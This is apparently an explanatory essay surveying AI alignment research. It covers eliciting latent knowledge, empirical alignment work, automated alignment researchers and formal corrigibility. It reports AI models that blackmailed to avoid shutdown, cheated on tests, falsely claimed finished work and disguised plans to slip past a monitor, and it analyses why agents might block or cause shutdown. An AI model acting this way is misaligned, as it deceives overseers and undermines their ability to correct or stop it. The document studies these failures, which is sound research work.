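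AI assistants could help people label more scenes correctly by teaching them more science. However, training assistants that could explain everything the predictor had learned might take far more computing power than training the predictor itself, in which case the method would no longer be competitive.

Another fix keeps the labels the same, but training could penalise the reporter for the amount of calculation behind its answers, counting both its own and the part of the predictor's that it uses. The predictor calculates the video last. A human simulator depends on what the video will show, so it needs more of the predictor's calculation than a direct translator, which can get its answer from an earlier stage. Suppose a thief puts a fake picture in front of the camera and takes the diamond, and much later the picture tears. The direct translator can answer as soon as the predictor has calculated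 that the thief takes the diamond. The human simulator also needs the predictor's later calculation of whether the picture will tear, because that determines what people will believe.

This fix fails against a more careful thief, who first makes the camera show the diamond permanently and then takes the diamond only if nobody can find out.

1. When he tampers with the camera, the predictor has not yet worked out whether he will take the diamond.
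2. It can already work out that people will believe the diamond is safe.
3. A reporter could save time by answering "safe" as soon as it finds that either the diamond will stay or people will believe it stayed.
4. If this shortcut ever saves computation in training, the penalty can favour a reporter that uses it.

The resulting reporter would hide the thefts that people most need it to reveal.

### The prize contest

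In January and February 2022 ARC offered prizes for new proposals and received 197, according to the Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results*. It awarded 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honourable mentions of $1,000 each, for a total of $274,000. To win a prize, a proposal had to overcome the counterexamples that ARC had listed so far. None of the winning proposals solved ELK, and ARC answered each main group of them with further counterexamples.

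Sam Marks won a prize for a proposal based on continuity. In one example, a thief repeatedly tries to steal the diamond by raising a screen that shows a film of it. He takes one second on the first attempt, half a second on the next, and so on, until on the tenth attempt the screen goes up between two frames of the video. The ninth and tenth thefts are almost identical, so a direct translator gives almost the same answers about both, but a human simulator reports that the diamond is gone after each of the first nine and safe after the tenth. Training could therefore penalise reporters whose answers change sharply when the predictor's internal state has hardly changed.

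ARC's counterexample was a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Adding the word "not" hardly changes a sentence, but it reverses the meaning. An honest reporter's answers would also change abruptly, so the penalty might favour the human simulator.

Other winning proposals were harder to refute. The largest group rewarded a reporter if its answers helped another AI with some task. A dishonest reporter could get around the simplest versions by hiding a code in its choice of words. The better versions prevented this, so to refute them ARC had to suppose that the reporter could hide its code in the details of an invented but believable account of the world, which ARC considered a substantial extra assumption. The entrants had apparently made failure less likely, but their proposals still did not meet a standard that allows no failures.

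ARC was surprised by how many entrants arrived at ideas it had already considered. This may be because there are few natural approaches to the problem, but the entrants had also started from ARC's description of it.

### Whether the worst case is too hard

Many people told Christiano that his task was impossible, since any algorithm will surely fail under some conditions. Even if they are right, the real problem could still be easy. For example, "Eliciting Latent Knowledge" says that the simplest training method might produce an honest reporter in practice, but rejects the method because it might not.

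*Worst-case thinking in AI alignment* explains when worst-case reasoning is appropriate. A misaligned AI searching for ways past its overseers needs only one, so blocking most of them achieves little. But ordinary training does not search for dangerous models. If it could produce a few dangerous models among many safe ones, it matters how common the dangerous ones are, and a counterexample shows only that they are possible.

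The same post also gives a reason to study the worst case anyway. Cryptographers assume that an eavesdropper reads every message, although this is usually false, because a method that keeps messages private under that assumption will also work in easier conditions. Christiano and colleagues have a more urgent reason, because they fear that a method suited to human-level AI could fail soon afterwards, with little warning and too little time to replace it. The case for worst-case work is therefore strongest if AI progress is fast. If progress is slow and failures become visible early, researchers could repair a method that works only in typical cases.

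In *My research methodology*, Christiano guessed that there was a 25 to 50 per cent chance of finding a method that no plausible story could break. Later in 2021 he put the chance that ELK could be solved in the worst case at perhaps 50 per cent. He also thought there was perhaps a 50 per cent chance that no big theoretical insights were coming and only experimental work would matter. He therefore wanted researchers to do theoretical and experimental work at the same time.

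Part of his optimism came from theoretical computer science and mathematics, where he thinks people surprisingly often either solve a problem or find out why they can't. He accepted that worst-case alignment could be as hard as P versus NP, but thought problems that hard were rare. Even then the work would have some value, since people who failed to settle P versus NP have at least learned why it is hard. He applied this comparison only to the worst-case problem, and regarded the "real" alignment problem as a messy practical one. He says elsewhere in the post that academics typically choose problems that look tractable. Nobody chose alignment for that reason, so his evidence may also be biased.

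### Bridges and malicious files

Christiano also has a strong intuition that people could avoid egregious misalignment if they knew what they were doing. He originally called it an "extreme and somewhat strange failure mode". One commenter found this bizarre, arguing that optimising a system for almost any goal would lead to egregious misalignment by default. Christiano changed the wording but defended the intuition with an example. Opening a malicious compressed file should not cause a computer to record its owner's keystrokes and send them to a stranger. Careless code might allow this, but he thinks good programmers should be able to prevent it however compression turns out to work.

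By contrast, he wrote that if somebody asked whether it should be possible to design a bridge that stands even in the worst case, his first reaction would be "why would that be possible?" Another commenter suggested that the two cases differ because a heavy enough load will break any bridge, whereas there may be some way to build an AI that does not turn against its makers.

Someone else used bridges to defend Christiano's original wording. Most possible bridge designs would collapse immediately, but a person could reliably make money by betting that newly finished bridges will stand. Similarly, most possible AI systems could be dangerous even if the ones engineers build are not. Someone pointed out in reply that somebody has to be able to sketch a bridge that would stand, and nobody can yet do this for aligned AI. Another reader asked whether bridges had not often fallen down in the thousands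 of years before people had exact models of them.

These replies are good reasons not to expect safety by default, but they don't show that a safe design is impossible. Christiano's method is meant for finding out whether one is possible. His comparison with software doesn't show that such a design exists, either. He admitted that it would be "crazy to be confident" based on intuitions like this one, though he thought they justified giving the project even odds.

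### What counts as plausible

Rohin Shah, another alignment researcher, asked how Christiano decides that a failure story is convincing enough to make him look for a new algorithm. Christiano replied that he treats a story as plausible until somebody shows that it isn't. A different reader noted that the method depends on what "plausible" means. If it includes everything physically possible, the standard is extremely strict, but if it means "reasonably likely", the method is no longer about the worst case. Christiano agreed that there was a spectrum and saw no need to draw a firm line, as long as the remaining stories became less plausible over time.

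For ELK, he and his co-authors tried to avoid the difficulty by counting only clear failures. A failure counted only if the model understood the question, gave a plainly false answer, and used the true answer in making its predictions. They had no formal definition of what a model "knows", but thought they could do without one until somebody produced a proposal whose only failures were debatable. ARC still had to make what it called "fuzzy judgment calls" when awarding prizes, and admitted that its standards had changed slightly between the two halves of the contest.

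Christiano compares this stage with the beginnings of modern cryptography, when researchers told stories about how someone might learn a secret and gradually arrived at formal definitions. Wei Dai, who had drawn the same comparison, asked why it had not made Christiano much more pessimistic. Christiano answered that theorists can usually describe an attack on a practical system before it happens, and that the people who build the systems tend not to prioritize security much. He was speaking from experience and had not checked particular cases. If he is right, searching for failure stories is a good way to find real weaknesses. But cryptographers eventually agreed on definitions of security that they could use in proofs, whereas the ELK report has no such definition of the knowledge a model is supposed to reveal.

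## The view that alignment is experimental and engineering work

Christiano compared his work with the early days of cryptography. Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist at Harvard, compares AI safety with computer security as a whole and reaches a different conclusion. In *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025), he expects AI safety to need defence in depth, the security engineers' practice of adding many imperfect protections so that one can stop what another lets through. He denies that one brilliant idea will make AI safe.

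If each of four protections misses one attack in ten and they fail independently, about one attack in 10,000 gets past all four. If they all miss the same attacks, one in ten gets through. Extra protections therefore help most when they fail for different reasons.

Barak thinks people have to build much of this protection before they know which ideas it will be used to apply. For example, finding a flaw in a program helps little unless its maker can already send a signed fix to everyone's devices. People are also slow to adopt good practice. Researchers knew by 1996 that MD5, a method of making short fingerprints of files, had weaknesses, and practical attacks appeared in 2004, but many systems still used it in 2020. Barak also puts detection ahead of prevention, because an attacker seeking dangerous information has to get past a model's refusals only once but has to avoid detection by a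 monitor on every query.

Treating alignment as engineering doesn't make it easy. About one commercial flight in 16 million ends in a fatal accident, but airlines and engineers took 50 years to cut deaths per kilometre travelled roughly a hundredfold. Barak doubts that AI developers have 50 years, and they have no single measure of success like a safe landing. In *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* (2026), he wrote that models had become more aligned as they became more capable, but not by enough to match the higher stakes. He still did not think that "all alignment is missing is one clever idea". He wanted ways to use more computing power to improve honesty and monitoring, and he expected finding them to take many rounds of experiments.

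His argument depends on future systems being largely scaled-up versions of current ones, so that lessons from current systems still apply. *How Hard a Problem is Alignment?* also expects alignment to resemble nuclear or air safety, but allows that some of the layers may depend on a science nobody has developed yet. Engineers could not have made aircraft safe without aerodynamics. If alignment is like that, it needs both a new theory and a lot of engineering.

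### Aaronson's two requirements

In a 2023 interview with Daniel Filan on the podcast AXRP, Scott Aaronson gave a more general reason for working on existing systems. He said that to make progress, a science needs either a clear mathematical theory or experiments and data. Each gives researchers something outside themselves that can show they are wrong.

Researchers in Aaronson's own field, quantum computing, had worked out mathematically what a quantum computer would be by the 1990s, but the first experiments large enough to interest theorists came only about three years before the interview. Deep learning, by contrast, has almost no theory to explain its success, but people can try things on an enormous scale and keep what works.

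Aaronson thought that for decades alignment had neither a mathematical theory nor experiments to guide it. MIRI's reasoning about what an arbitrarily powerful mind would do reminded him of theology, which he meant as a description, not an insult. Language models changed his opinion because people could now misuse real systems and researchers could measure whether a remedy helped. In *Reform AI Alignment* (2022), he called research on existing systems "one of the only ways to get feedback from the world" about safety ideas.

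He sees some similarity between alignment and P versus NP. When people ask whether anyone has made progress on P versus NP, he answers that researchers have solved many smaller problems that any proof would probably require solving, though nobody knows how much work is left. He feels much the same about making language models safer, but he thinks researchers can learn about alignment from experiments.

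Daniel Kokotajlo, an AI forecaster, agreed in a reply to the 2022 post that people have a terrible record of solving problems without feedback, and said this was why he was so pessimistic. He asked how studying the failures of DALL-E, an image generator, could show which methods would work on an agent capable of deceiving its makers.

Aaronson replied to Filan that the ability to deceive would probably develop gradually. When somebody asked GPT to write a sorting program that secretly treated the number five differently, it produced code with a condition named "not five" that was true when the number was five. Aaronson compared this to a preschooler's deceit and expected researchers to practise on better liars as they appeared. He agreed that the problem sounded impossible if AI systems instead went straight from seeming harmless to plotting in secret. The value of current experiments therefore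 depends partly on how smoothly dangerous abilities develop.

### Model organisms and measured remedies

Researchers can deliberately train an AI model to misbehave, which lets them study some failures before they arise by accident. Such a model is called a model organism, after the fruit flies and other easily studied species that biologists use. Because the researchers introduced the fault, they know what to look for and can measure whether a remedy removes it. They can also learn how easily the fault arises, which gives some idea of whether ordinary training might produce it.

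*Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* describes an experiment in which Hubinger and his colleagues trained a model on invented documents about an AI that flatters its reward model, the program that scores its answers during training. They then trained the model to show some of the traits in the documents, and it developed the others without further training. Hubinger hopes that good traits might spread the same way, so that developers could train the ones they can check and the model would develop the rest.

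Bad traits can spread too. Hubinger reports that models that learned to cheat in the environments Anthropic uses for its products became badly misaligned in other ways. One partial remedy is inoculation prompting, in which the training instructions permit the cheating so that the model is less likely to associate it with bad behaviour in general.

Jan Leike, who leads Anthropic's Alignment Science team, argues in *Alignment is not solved* (2026) that remedies like these are grounds for optimism. The subtitle adds that alignment "increasingly looks solvable". Early in 2025 he was worried. Companies were training models much more heavily by reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results, and several of these models lied or cheated on programming tests. In test scenarios, most would blackmail people to avoid being shut down.

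Anthropic measures such behaviour mainly through automated audits. One AI puts the model under test in a situation, such as an imminent shutdown, and tries to make it misbehave. Another AI judges the transcript. Leike says that a modest amount of training data aimed at blackmail and similar behaviour cut the rate of both to essentially zero in Claude Sonnet 4.5, and that it has stayed there in later models.

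A model might pass such audits because it recognises them. Anthropic found that one of its training datasets was making Claude Opus 4.5 better at recognising tests, and removed the dataset. The finished model recognised fewer tests and misbehaved less, so Leike thinks recognition explains little of the improvement. This is the kind of external check Aaronson wanted, although Anthropic was checking its own models with tools that Leike calls "very imperfect".

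Ryan Greenblatt, chief scientist of the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, disagrees even about current models. In *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026), he describes models that exaggerate what they have done, play down problems and claim to have finished when they clearly haven't, mostly on larger and harder tasks. Companies' own tests support part of this. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) reports that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat 45 per cent of the time on impossible coding tasks, and that GPT-5.5 falsely claimed to have finished in 29 per cent of samples. Evidently, a model can score well on tests for one kind of misbehaviour and still often misbehave in another way.

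### Automated alignment researchers

If alignment mainly needs experiments, more labour should speed it up. Wen, Qiu and colleagues say in *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher* (2026) that the field has far more exciting research directions than people to pursue them. In August 2026 Anthropic published *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, in which Chen, Wen and Kirchner study whether AI agents could supply some of that labour.

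Chen and colleagues chose ten failures that existing benchmarks can measure, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false belief) and giving in to jailbreaks (prompts designed to get around a model's safeguards). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read the research literature, proposed a training method, applied it to a small open model for about 30 minutes on one graphics processor, and saw the model's score. The agents shared their results and tried again. They could not see the test questions or copy the behaviour of a stronger model, and a monitor read their code before it ran.

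The agents tried to raise the score on three to five benchmarks at once. With a perfect score set at 1, the share of the safety gap that a method closes on a benchmark is

(new score − original score) / (1 − original score)

A model that improves from 0.4 to 0.7 has closed half the gap. Chen and colleagues combined the shares with a geometric mean, which multiplies n numbers and takes the nth root. Shares of 0.9, 0.9 and 0 have an ordinary average of 0.6 but a geometric mean of 0, so an agent could not do well by ignoring one benchmark. They disqualified methods that significantly damaged the model's mathematics, general knowledge or ability to follow instructions.

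According to Anthropic's summary, the best methods closed between 26 and 96 per cent of the gap, depending on the failure. For all ten failures, the best method also improved the score on a benchmark the agents had never seen. The methods that the researchers then tested on models up to 4.7 times larger still worked.

Chen and colleagues also collected 30 ideas from 28 people with an average of 2.5 years' experience in AI safety, covering seven of the ten failures. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after the agents had searched for an average of 6.4 hours. On three of the seven, no human idea both preserved the model's abilities and scored above zero. On the other four, the agents needed an average of 8.6 hours to beat the best human idea.

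In Anthropic's most striking comparison, on deception, the agents closed 85 per cent of the gap and the human researchers closed 20 per cent. But the human figure averages six people's proposals, while the agents' figure averages the best result from each search. Anthropic also says that the agents' best method was only 20 per cent better than the best human proposal. Chen and colleagues do not treat the comparison as a direct contest, because the people could not see their scores and try again, while the agents' figure was the best of roughly 150 attempts.

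The agents made large gains on these failures through repeated attempts with known methods rather than original ideas, which supports Barak's view of the work. On sycophancy, 98 per cent of their methods trained the model on its own non-sycophantic answers, a variation on a published technique. The variety of their ideas stayed flat or fell slightly while their scores rose. In 30 further runs, the researchers gave agents a human idea to start from, and these runs did about as well as 30 without one.

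It provides much less evidence about failures that nobody can measure. Chen and colleagues contrast their task with eliciting latent knowledge, where people may be unable to tell whether the model's answer is true. They also note that some failures may be too new or too rare to have a benchmark, and that others may appear only when an agent works for days. They did not test whether the gains would survive further reinforcement learning. The version on Anthropic's blog has a bolder title, *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, which omits "well-characterized".

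In a smaller experiment, Claude Sonnet 5 tried to improve an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model. After 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, Sonnet had brought the early version to 65 per cent on an automated audit, compared with 72 per cent for the released Opus 4.8. This experiment is closer to the situation that worries people, in which a weaker system has to align a stronger one. But Sonnet was trying to raise scores on the same kind of audit that measured its success.

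Chen and colleagues also found that agents cheated in 39 of 1,601 attempts, usually by resubmitting an unchanged method to try for a higher score by chance. In eight cases an agent tried to disguise a forbidden plan to get it past the monitor. None of the methods reported as the study's best came from these attempts, but the researchers warn that their agents were not trying hard to avoid detection.

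### Hubinger's reply

Hubinger accepts that current models are mostly well aligned, but he thinks researchers have faced only the easy versions of the problem. So far, misaligned models have tended to write out their harmful reasoning where people can read it, misbehave openly and mistake invented scenarios for real ones. A remedy that works on them may not work on a model that hides its misalignment well.

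He gives two reasons to expect better-hidden misalignment. The first concerns the many characters a language model can imitate. Suppose it can play an AI from fiction or its own idea of a real superintelligence, and each has a good and a bad version. A weak model imitates a superintelligence poorly, so training that rewards success discards those superintelligence characters. A more capable model imitates them better, so the same training begins to favour them. The bad superintelligence could then first appear in a model strong enough to play it convincingly, after years of experiments on weaker models that could not.

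The second reason is training on long projects, which worries Hubinger most. He argues that enough of this training would produce agents that pursue their own goals over long periods. Most such agents would have a reason to appear aligned, because otherwise training might change their goals. Once an agent behaves as its trainers want, rewards for good results no longer push its goals in any particular direction, so the goals can stay misaligned.

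He changes his mind in response to evidence. In early 2024 he gave a 5 to 10 per cent chance that a model could become catastrophically misaligned just by learning to predict text at a large enough scale. After two years in which this had not happened, he lowered the figure to between 1 and 5 per cent.

Hubinger mostly proposes more experiments. He wants researchers to build model organisms of the long-project problem before it appears in real products, and to study models' internal computations, since a more capable model may get better at acting aligned without getting better at hiding its reasoning. But he expects that developers will eventually need a training method they can trust before they can check its results. Soares and Fallenstein also wanted such a method, but hoped to get it from a theory.

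### Whether people will be able to learn from mistakes

Transformer quotes Adrià Garriga-Alonso as writing that alignment is easier than expected because "we can fail at it many times and still be OK". He thinks this will remain true because training new models is so expensive, and progress has been so smooth, that no single model will suddenly gain a decisive advantage.

Bowkis and colleagues, who work at the UK's AI Security Institute, doubt that people can count on learning from mistakes. Most nineteenth-century physicists believed that light travelled through an invisible medium called the aether. Michelson and Morley's experiment of 1887 and Einstein's theory of 1905 eventually led physicists to abandon the idea, and nobody came to harm in the meantime. But people cannot safely give a sufficiently advanced AI the chance to do serious damage and see what happens. They have to test something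 else, such as its honesty in an evaluation, and judge how well the results predict its behaviour elsewhere. If they judge too optimistically, they may release a misaligned system before they discover the mistake.

Using AI systems to do the research could make these errors harder to find. Training rewards work that human reviewers approve of, so the mistakes that remain will tend to be the ones reviewers miss. Agents with the same training may also make the same mistakes, and a thousand experiments with a common flaw provide much less evidence than a thousand independent ones. Barak's layers of protection have the same problem if several of them rely on similar models.

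Leike accepts that alignment is still "on easy mode" and that the hard part, dealing with systems whose actions people can't understand, remains unsolved. He thinks people can avoid facing it directly by building an AI that is only as good as they are at alignment research and that they trust to do it well. People could still read and check its human-level work, and it could then work out how to align more powerful systems. Barak shares Leike's preference for experiments but is less hopeful about this plan. He expects companies to have given AI systems many dangerous responsibilities by the time a superhuman safety researcher exists. He also says that models have so far shown little sign of scheming, which lets developers use them to monitor one another. If that changed, even measuring alignment would become difficult.

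Aaronson has become more worried about the limits of experiments since 2023. His *Theory and AI Alignment*, based on an October 2025 talk, describes recent progress in alignment as "almost entirely empirical". He fears that ideas with only empirical support will stop working "when it counts", against a superintelligence. Any model that a reputable company releases will have said in testing that it wants to help people, but the tests don't show whether it will still act that way in situations unlike the ones it was trained on.

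In slides from 2023, Aaronson illustrated the difficulty with a puzzle from the philosopher Nelson Goodman. Something is "grue" if it is green until 1 January 2030 and blue afterwards. Every emerald examined so far fits both "green" and "grue", and examining more before 2030 will not help to decide between the two. People prefer "green" because it is simpler, and Aaronson suspects that a preference for simple rules also partly explains why neural networks often do well on unfamiliar cases. He would like theorems that explain when they will do well, but after several years of applying theoretical computer science to alignment, he wrote that he still had no "systematic answer" to what theorists could contribute.

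## Attempts to define an aligned AI mathematically

Theorists can contribute most once somebody has stated exactly what there is to prove. Several researchers have tried to state this for alignment. Some define the whole relationship between a person and a helpful machine, while others define only part of it, such as whether the machine lets people switch it off.

### Assistance games

In an assistance game, a person and a robot work towards the same goal, but only the person knows what it is. Dylan Hadfield-Menell, Stuart Russell and colleagues at Berkeley gave the standard definition in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2016), and *AssistanceZero* (2025) also credits Alan Fern and colleagues with a version from 2014.

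The definition lists the possible states of the world, the actions available to the person and the robot, and the probability that a pair of actions leads from one state to another. It also includes a reward function R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where s is the state, a_H is the person's action, a_R is the robot's action, and θ stands for what the person wants. Both receive the same reward. The person knows θ, while the robot starts with a probability for each possible value and updates these probabilities as it watches the person. A solution is a pair of policies (rules for choosing actions), one for the person and one for the robot, that together earn the highest expected reward.

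*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) uses a very small game of this kind to study when a robot would let a person switch it off. The robot is considering an action worth U to the person. It can act immediately, switch itself off (worth 0), or announce its plan and wait for the person to either let it go ahead or switch it off.

Suppose the action is equally likely to be worth +10 or −10, and the person knows which. Acting immediately has an expected value of 0. If the robot waits, the person allows the good action and stops the bad one, so the expected value is ½ × 10 + ½ × 0 = 5. The robot therefore leaves its off switch alone, although nobody gave it a separate rule about off switches. In general, the advantage of waiting over the better of the other two options is

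Δ = min{ E[U | U > 0] Pr(U > 0), E[−U | U < 0] Pr(U < 0) }

The first term is what the robot gains by waiting instead of switching itself off, and the second is what it gains by waiting instead of acting. Both are positive whenever the robot thinks the action could turn out either good or bad. In the example, both equal 5.

The result depends on the person being rational, meaning that they always allow actions that are good for them and stop those that are bad. Suppose the robot is 90 per cent sure that an action is worth +10 and otherwise expects it to be worth -10, so that acting immediately is worth 8 on average. Waiting for a person who never makes mistakes is worth 9, but waiting for one who chooses wrongly a fifth of the time is worth only 7, so the robot goes ahead without asking. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car that is taking a toddler to preschool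 and should not let the toddler switch it off.

*The Off-Switch Game* also models people who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. The robot then waits for the person's decision if it is uncertain enough to make up for the person's unreliability. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the assumptions behind this calculation typically unrealistic, and works out what the robot would do for any beliefs it might have and any pattern of human error.

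Designers cannot solve the problem by making the robot more uncertain about U than its evidence warrants, because that makes it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found that this loss grows with the number of actions the robot can choose from. Their model assumes that the robot can learn about U only from the person's decision. If the robot had another source of information, it might disable its switch, learn about U from that source, and then decide for itself.

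*Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) had already raised a more basic objection. An agent that is uncertain about its goal still needs a rule for working out what the goal is, and its programmers can get that rule wrong. If they told it to maximise people's internal satisfaction, it might study whether opiates or stimulants satisfy people more, and then resist anyone who tried to stop it drugging them. In an assistance game, this rule connects the person's behaviour with θ, but the definition doesn't provide one that fits real people.

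Recent work has mostly made the games easier to solve. Earlier experiments used small grids and about ten possible reward settings, with goals such as collecting lemons. *AssistanceZero* handles about 10^400 possible goals. *Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) reports that full planning is still too slow while a robot is operating, and gives an exact solution for cases where the robot can settle its uncertainty in one step.

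*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) considers a person and an assistant who interact for T rounds and learn as they go. Its benchmark is about 63 per cent of what the best pair of policies, chosen with hindsight, would have earned. It proves that the players fall short of this by at most T^(3/4), or √T if they agree on a simple code beforehand, ignoring constants and slower-growing factors. Over 10,000 rounds, these bounds are 1,000 and 100. All three papers study how to play the game well and leave open whether the game describes people accurately.

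### The shutdown button

An AI system is corrigible if it does not resist being corrected or shut down. In *Utility indifference*, Armstrong (2010) imagined someone ready to detonate explosives to destroy an AI if it turned against people. A sufficiently clever AI would take control of the explosives or the person, so Armstrong looked for a way to make the AI indifferent to whether the explosives went off.

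Soares and colleagues turned this into a problem about a shutdown button. The agent acts, sees whether its programmers have pressed the button, and acts again. The programmers have one utility function for normal operation, U_N, and another that rewards shutting down, U_S. A solution is any utility function that combines the two so that the agent shuts down when somebody presses the button, has no reason to cause or prevent this, builds only machines that also obey the button, and otherwise pursues U_N.

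Suppose an agent gets a utility of 10 from normal operation and 4 from shutdown, and there is an even chance that somebody presses the shutdown button. Its expected utility is 7. If it could block the button by giving up 1 unit of utility, it would get 9, so it would block the button. If shutdown were worth more than 10, the agent would instead want somebody to press the button, and might deliberately do something harmful to make that happen. *A Pedagogical Guide to Corrigibility* points out that these results follow directly from maximising expected utility, not from anything special about shutdown.

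A compensating payment removes both incentives. For a first action a, the payment is

f(a) = E[U_N | nobody presses; a] − E[U_S | somebody presses; a]

In the example, this is 10 − 4 = 6. Shutdown is now worth 4 + 6 = 10, the same as normal operation, so the agent will not give up any utility to change the chance that somebody presses the button.

The agent also has no incentive to keep the button working. For example, an agent writing software for construction machines might have two versions to choose from. One stops the machines when somebody presses the button, and its normal operation is worth 10. The other ignores the button but is slightly cheaper, so its normal operation is worth 10.01. A shutdown with the machines still running would be a disaster, worth −1,000. The compensation for the cheaper version is 10.01 + 1,000 = 1,010.01, which cancels out the disaster and leaves the agent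 with 10.01 whether or not anybody presses the button. Since 10.01 is more than 10, the agent chooses the cheaper version.

The compensating utility can even give the agent a reason to press the button itself. Suppose the agent gets a utility of 10 if a coin lands heads and 0 if it lands tails, so watching the coin has an expected utility of 5. If it instead builds an arm that presses the button whenever the coin lands tails, the button stays unpressed only after heads. The unpressed case is then worth 10, and the compensating utility raises the pressed case to 10 as well. The agent therefore builds the arm, as if pressing the button could make heads more likely.

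Soares and colleagues thought that a different way of reasoning about conditions might fix the coin problem, but the construction problem seemed harder. They also admitted that it was unrealistic to assume programmers could write down U_S. An agent halfway through constructing a building might endanger people if it stopped at once, but dismantling the building first could keep the agent running for days. "Shutting down" therefore still has no formal definition. They concluded that the problem was wide open.

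*From Barriers to Alignment to the First Formal Corrigibility* claims that the problem is no longer open. The post summarises two papers for a conference in January 2026. One argues that aligning an AI with all human values is computationally intractable. The other presents what the post calls the first rigorous guarantees of corrigibility, for a narrow class of objectives. The guarantees cover agents that can see only part of their surroundings, and they limit how often errors in learning or planning would lead to failure. If the proofs are right, the question from 2015 has a formal answer, but developers would still have to show that a trained neural network makes errors as small as the guarantees require.

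### Thornley's theorems and incomplete preferences

The philosopher Elliott Thornley showed that the problem with the shutdown button is not specific to one way of combining utility functions. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) explains the first of his theorems, in which an agent can leave the button alone or make it more or less likely that somebody presses it. Thornley assumes six things about how the agent chooses. Most are ordinary consistency conditions, such as that the agent wants a higher chance of whatever it likes better. He also assumes that the agent plans by predicting its own later choices, and that it cares only about the results of interfering with the button, not about the interference itself.

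Under these assumptions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if nobody presses the button will reliably try to prevent a press. If it prefers the outcome it expects after a press, it will try to cause one. With the earlier values of 10 without a press and 4 with one, leaving the chance of a press at 50 per cent gives an expected value of 7, while cutting it to 10 per cent gives 9.4.

To avoid the theorem's conclusion, the agent must have no preference between the two outcomes. Thornley suggests leaving a gap in the agent's preferences rather than making it exactly indifferent, because a small improvement to either outcome would give an indifferent agent a preference. People have such gaps too. Someone who can't choose between two careers usually still can't after one employer offers an extra pound.

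Building on this idea, Carissa Cullen and colleagues trained small agents to have preferences only between histories of the same length. The agents moved around a grid collecting coins and could press a button to make the game last longer. If p_l is the probability that the game has length l, the agent's neutrality is

−Σ p_l log₂ p_l

This score is highest when every game length is equally likely. The agents also received a score for usefulness, which compares the coins they collected with the most they could have collected in a game of the same length. Thorstad reports that the trained agents scored close to the maximum on both.

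Thorstad objects that agents neutral about game length give up too much. Suppose an agent can collect one coin in a short game or 100 in a long one. An ordinary agent learns to choose the long game. A perfectly neutral agent chooses each half the time and averages 50.5 coins, yet gets the maximum score on Cullen and colleagues' measure of usefulness. Thorstad adds that they know their measure differs from usefulness in the everyday sense.

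Thorstad also doubts that Thornley's theorem shows people would be unable to stop an AI from causing a catastrophe. If a person urgently asks an agent to shut down, the request is evidence that something is badly wrong, so an agent that cares about people may decide that shutting down is better. The agent may also dislike disobedience in itself, which would violate Thornley's last assumption. Thorstad compares this to his dog, which would rather eat something disgusting it has found on a walk but drops it when asked.

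Both replies work only if the agent already cares somewhat about what people want. The theorem remains a problem for an agent that doesn't care at all. Thorstad thinks that producing agents that care too little even to heed a warning of catastrophe would be a much worse failure than falling short of full alignment, and that anyone who expects this failure has to argue for it separately.

*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) combines the two lines of work by adding a shutdown instruction to an assistance game. The robot tries to satisfy the person's preferences and can block or cause its own shutdown. The paper defends both the uncertainty in assistance games and gaps in preferences like those Thornley proposes.

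### Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda

Vanessa Kosoy wants to base alignment on the mathematical theory of learning. The main thing to prove is an upper limit on an agent's regret, which compares its expected reward over T steps with that of the best policy for the same environment:

Regret(T) = reward of the best policy − reward of the agent

Bayesian regret is the average regret over all the environments the agent might be in, weighted by how likely each one seemed at the start. If it grows more slowly than the number of steps, T, the average regret per step shrinks towards zero. A comment under *My take on Vanessa Kosoy's take on AGI safety* claims that any reasonable learning algorithm must have this property for some natural set of starting probabilities. It adds that deep learning systems have it too, but that nobody can yet describe the right probabilities.

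An agent cannot always achieve this by trial and error. Suppose it must choose between two doors, one leading to a garden worth 1 a day and the other to an empty room that locks behind it forever. If it doesn't know which is which, it picks the empty room half the time, so its expected regret over T days is T/2 and its average loss per day stays at one half however large T is. If it can let a person who knows the doors choose for it, its regret falls to zero, but the bound then depends on what the person does. Another comment under the same post notes that one of Kosoy's example schemes needs people to help in certain ways, such as by accurately estimating their chance of success.

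A low-regret agent is good at earning reward, which makes it safe only if the reward represents what people want. *The Learning-Theoretic Agenda* (2023) proposes physicalist superimitation, a method designed to learn a user's values reliably and act on them. The agent would use a mathematical description of the universe to work out which part of it is the user and what that user's utility function is. Solving the problem would mean proving that the agent has low regret by the user's own standards. Nobody has yet shown that the method would identify the right user, or values that the user would recognise as their own.

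The agenda is still active. ALTER (2025), the Israeli organisation that had housed Kosoy's team, reported that the team had become a separate organisation and that one of its members had presented a paper at COLT, a conference on learning theory. In June 2025 Kosoy announced another paper, *Ambiguous Online Learning*, on learning from data that arrives one piece at a time. In 2026 ALTER reported that the work had funding until about the end of 2027, partly from the UK's AI Security Institute and Advanced Research and Invention Agency. Kosoy hopes people will eventually build superintelligent AI using a later version of the method, after much more theory and tests on smaller systems.

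### QACI

Tamsin Leake thought it was hard to predict whether mathematics like Kosoy's would find the right part of a user's mind, and proposed an alternative called QACI ("question-answer counterfactual interval"). Leake's organisation, Orthogonal, wants to give an AI a goal "fully made of math", according to *Orthogonal's formal goal alignment theory of change*. Orthogonal hopes that such a goal would keep its meaning as the AI revised its picture of the world, whereas a goal stated in human concepts might not.

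QACI starts with a real event in which somebody reads a question in a computer file, works on it for a while, and saves an answer. The AI's goal depends on what that person would have answered if the file had contained a different question. Leake and Persson set this out in *formalizing the QACI alignment formal goal*.

1. Consider every universe that a computer could simulate, and give more weight to the simpler ones.
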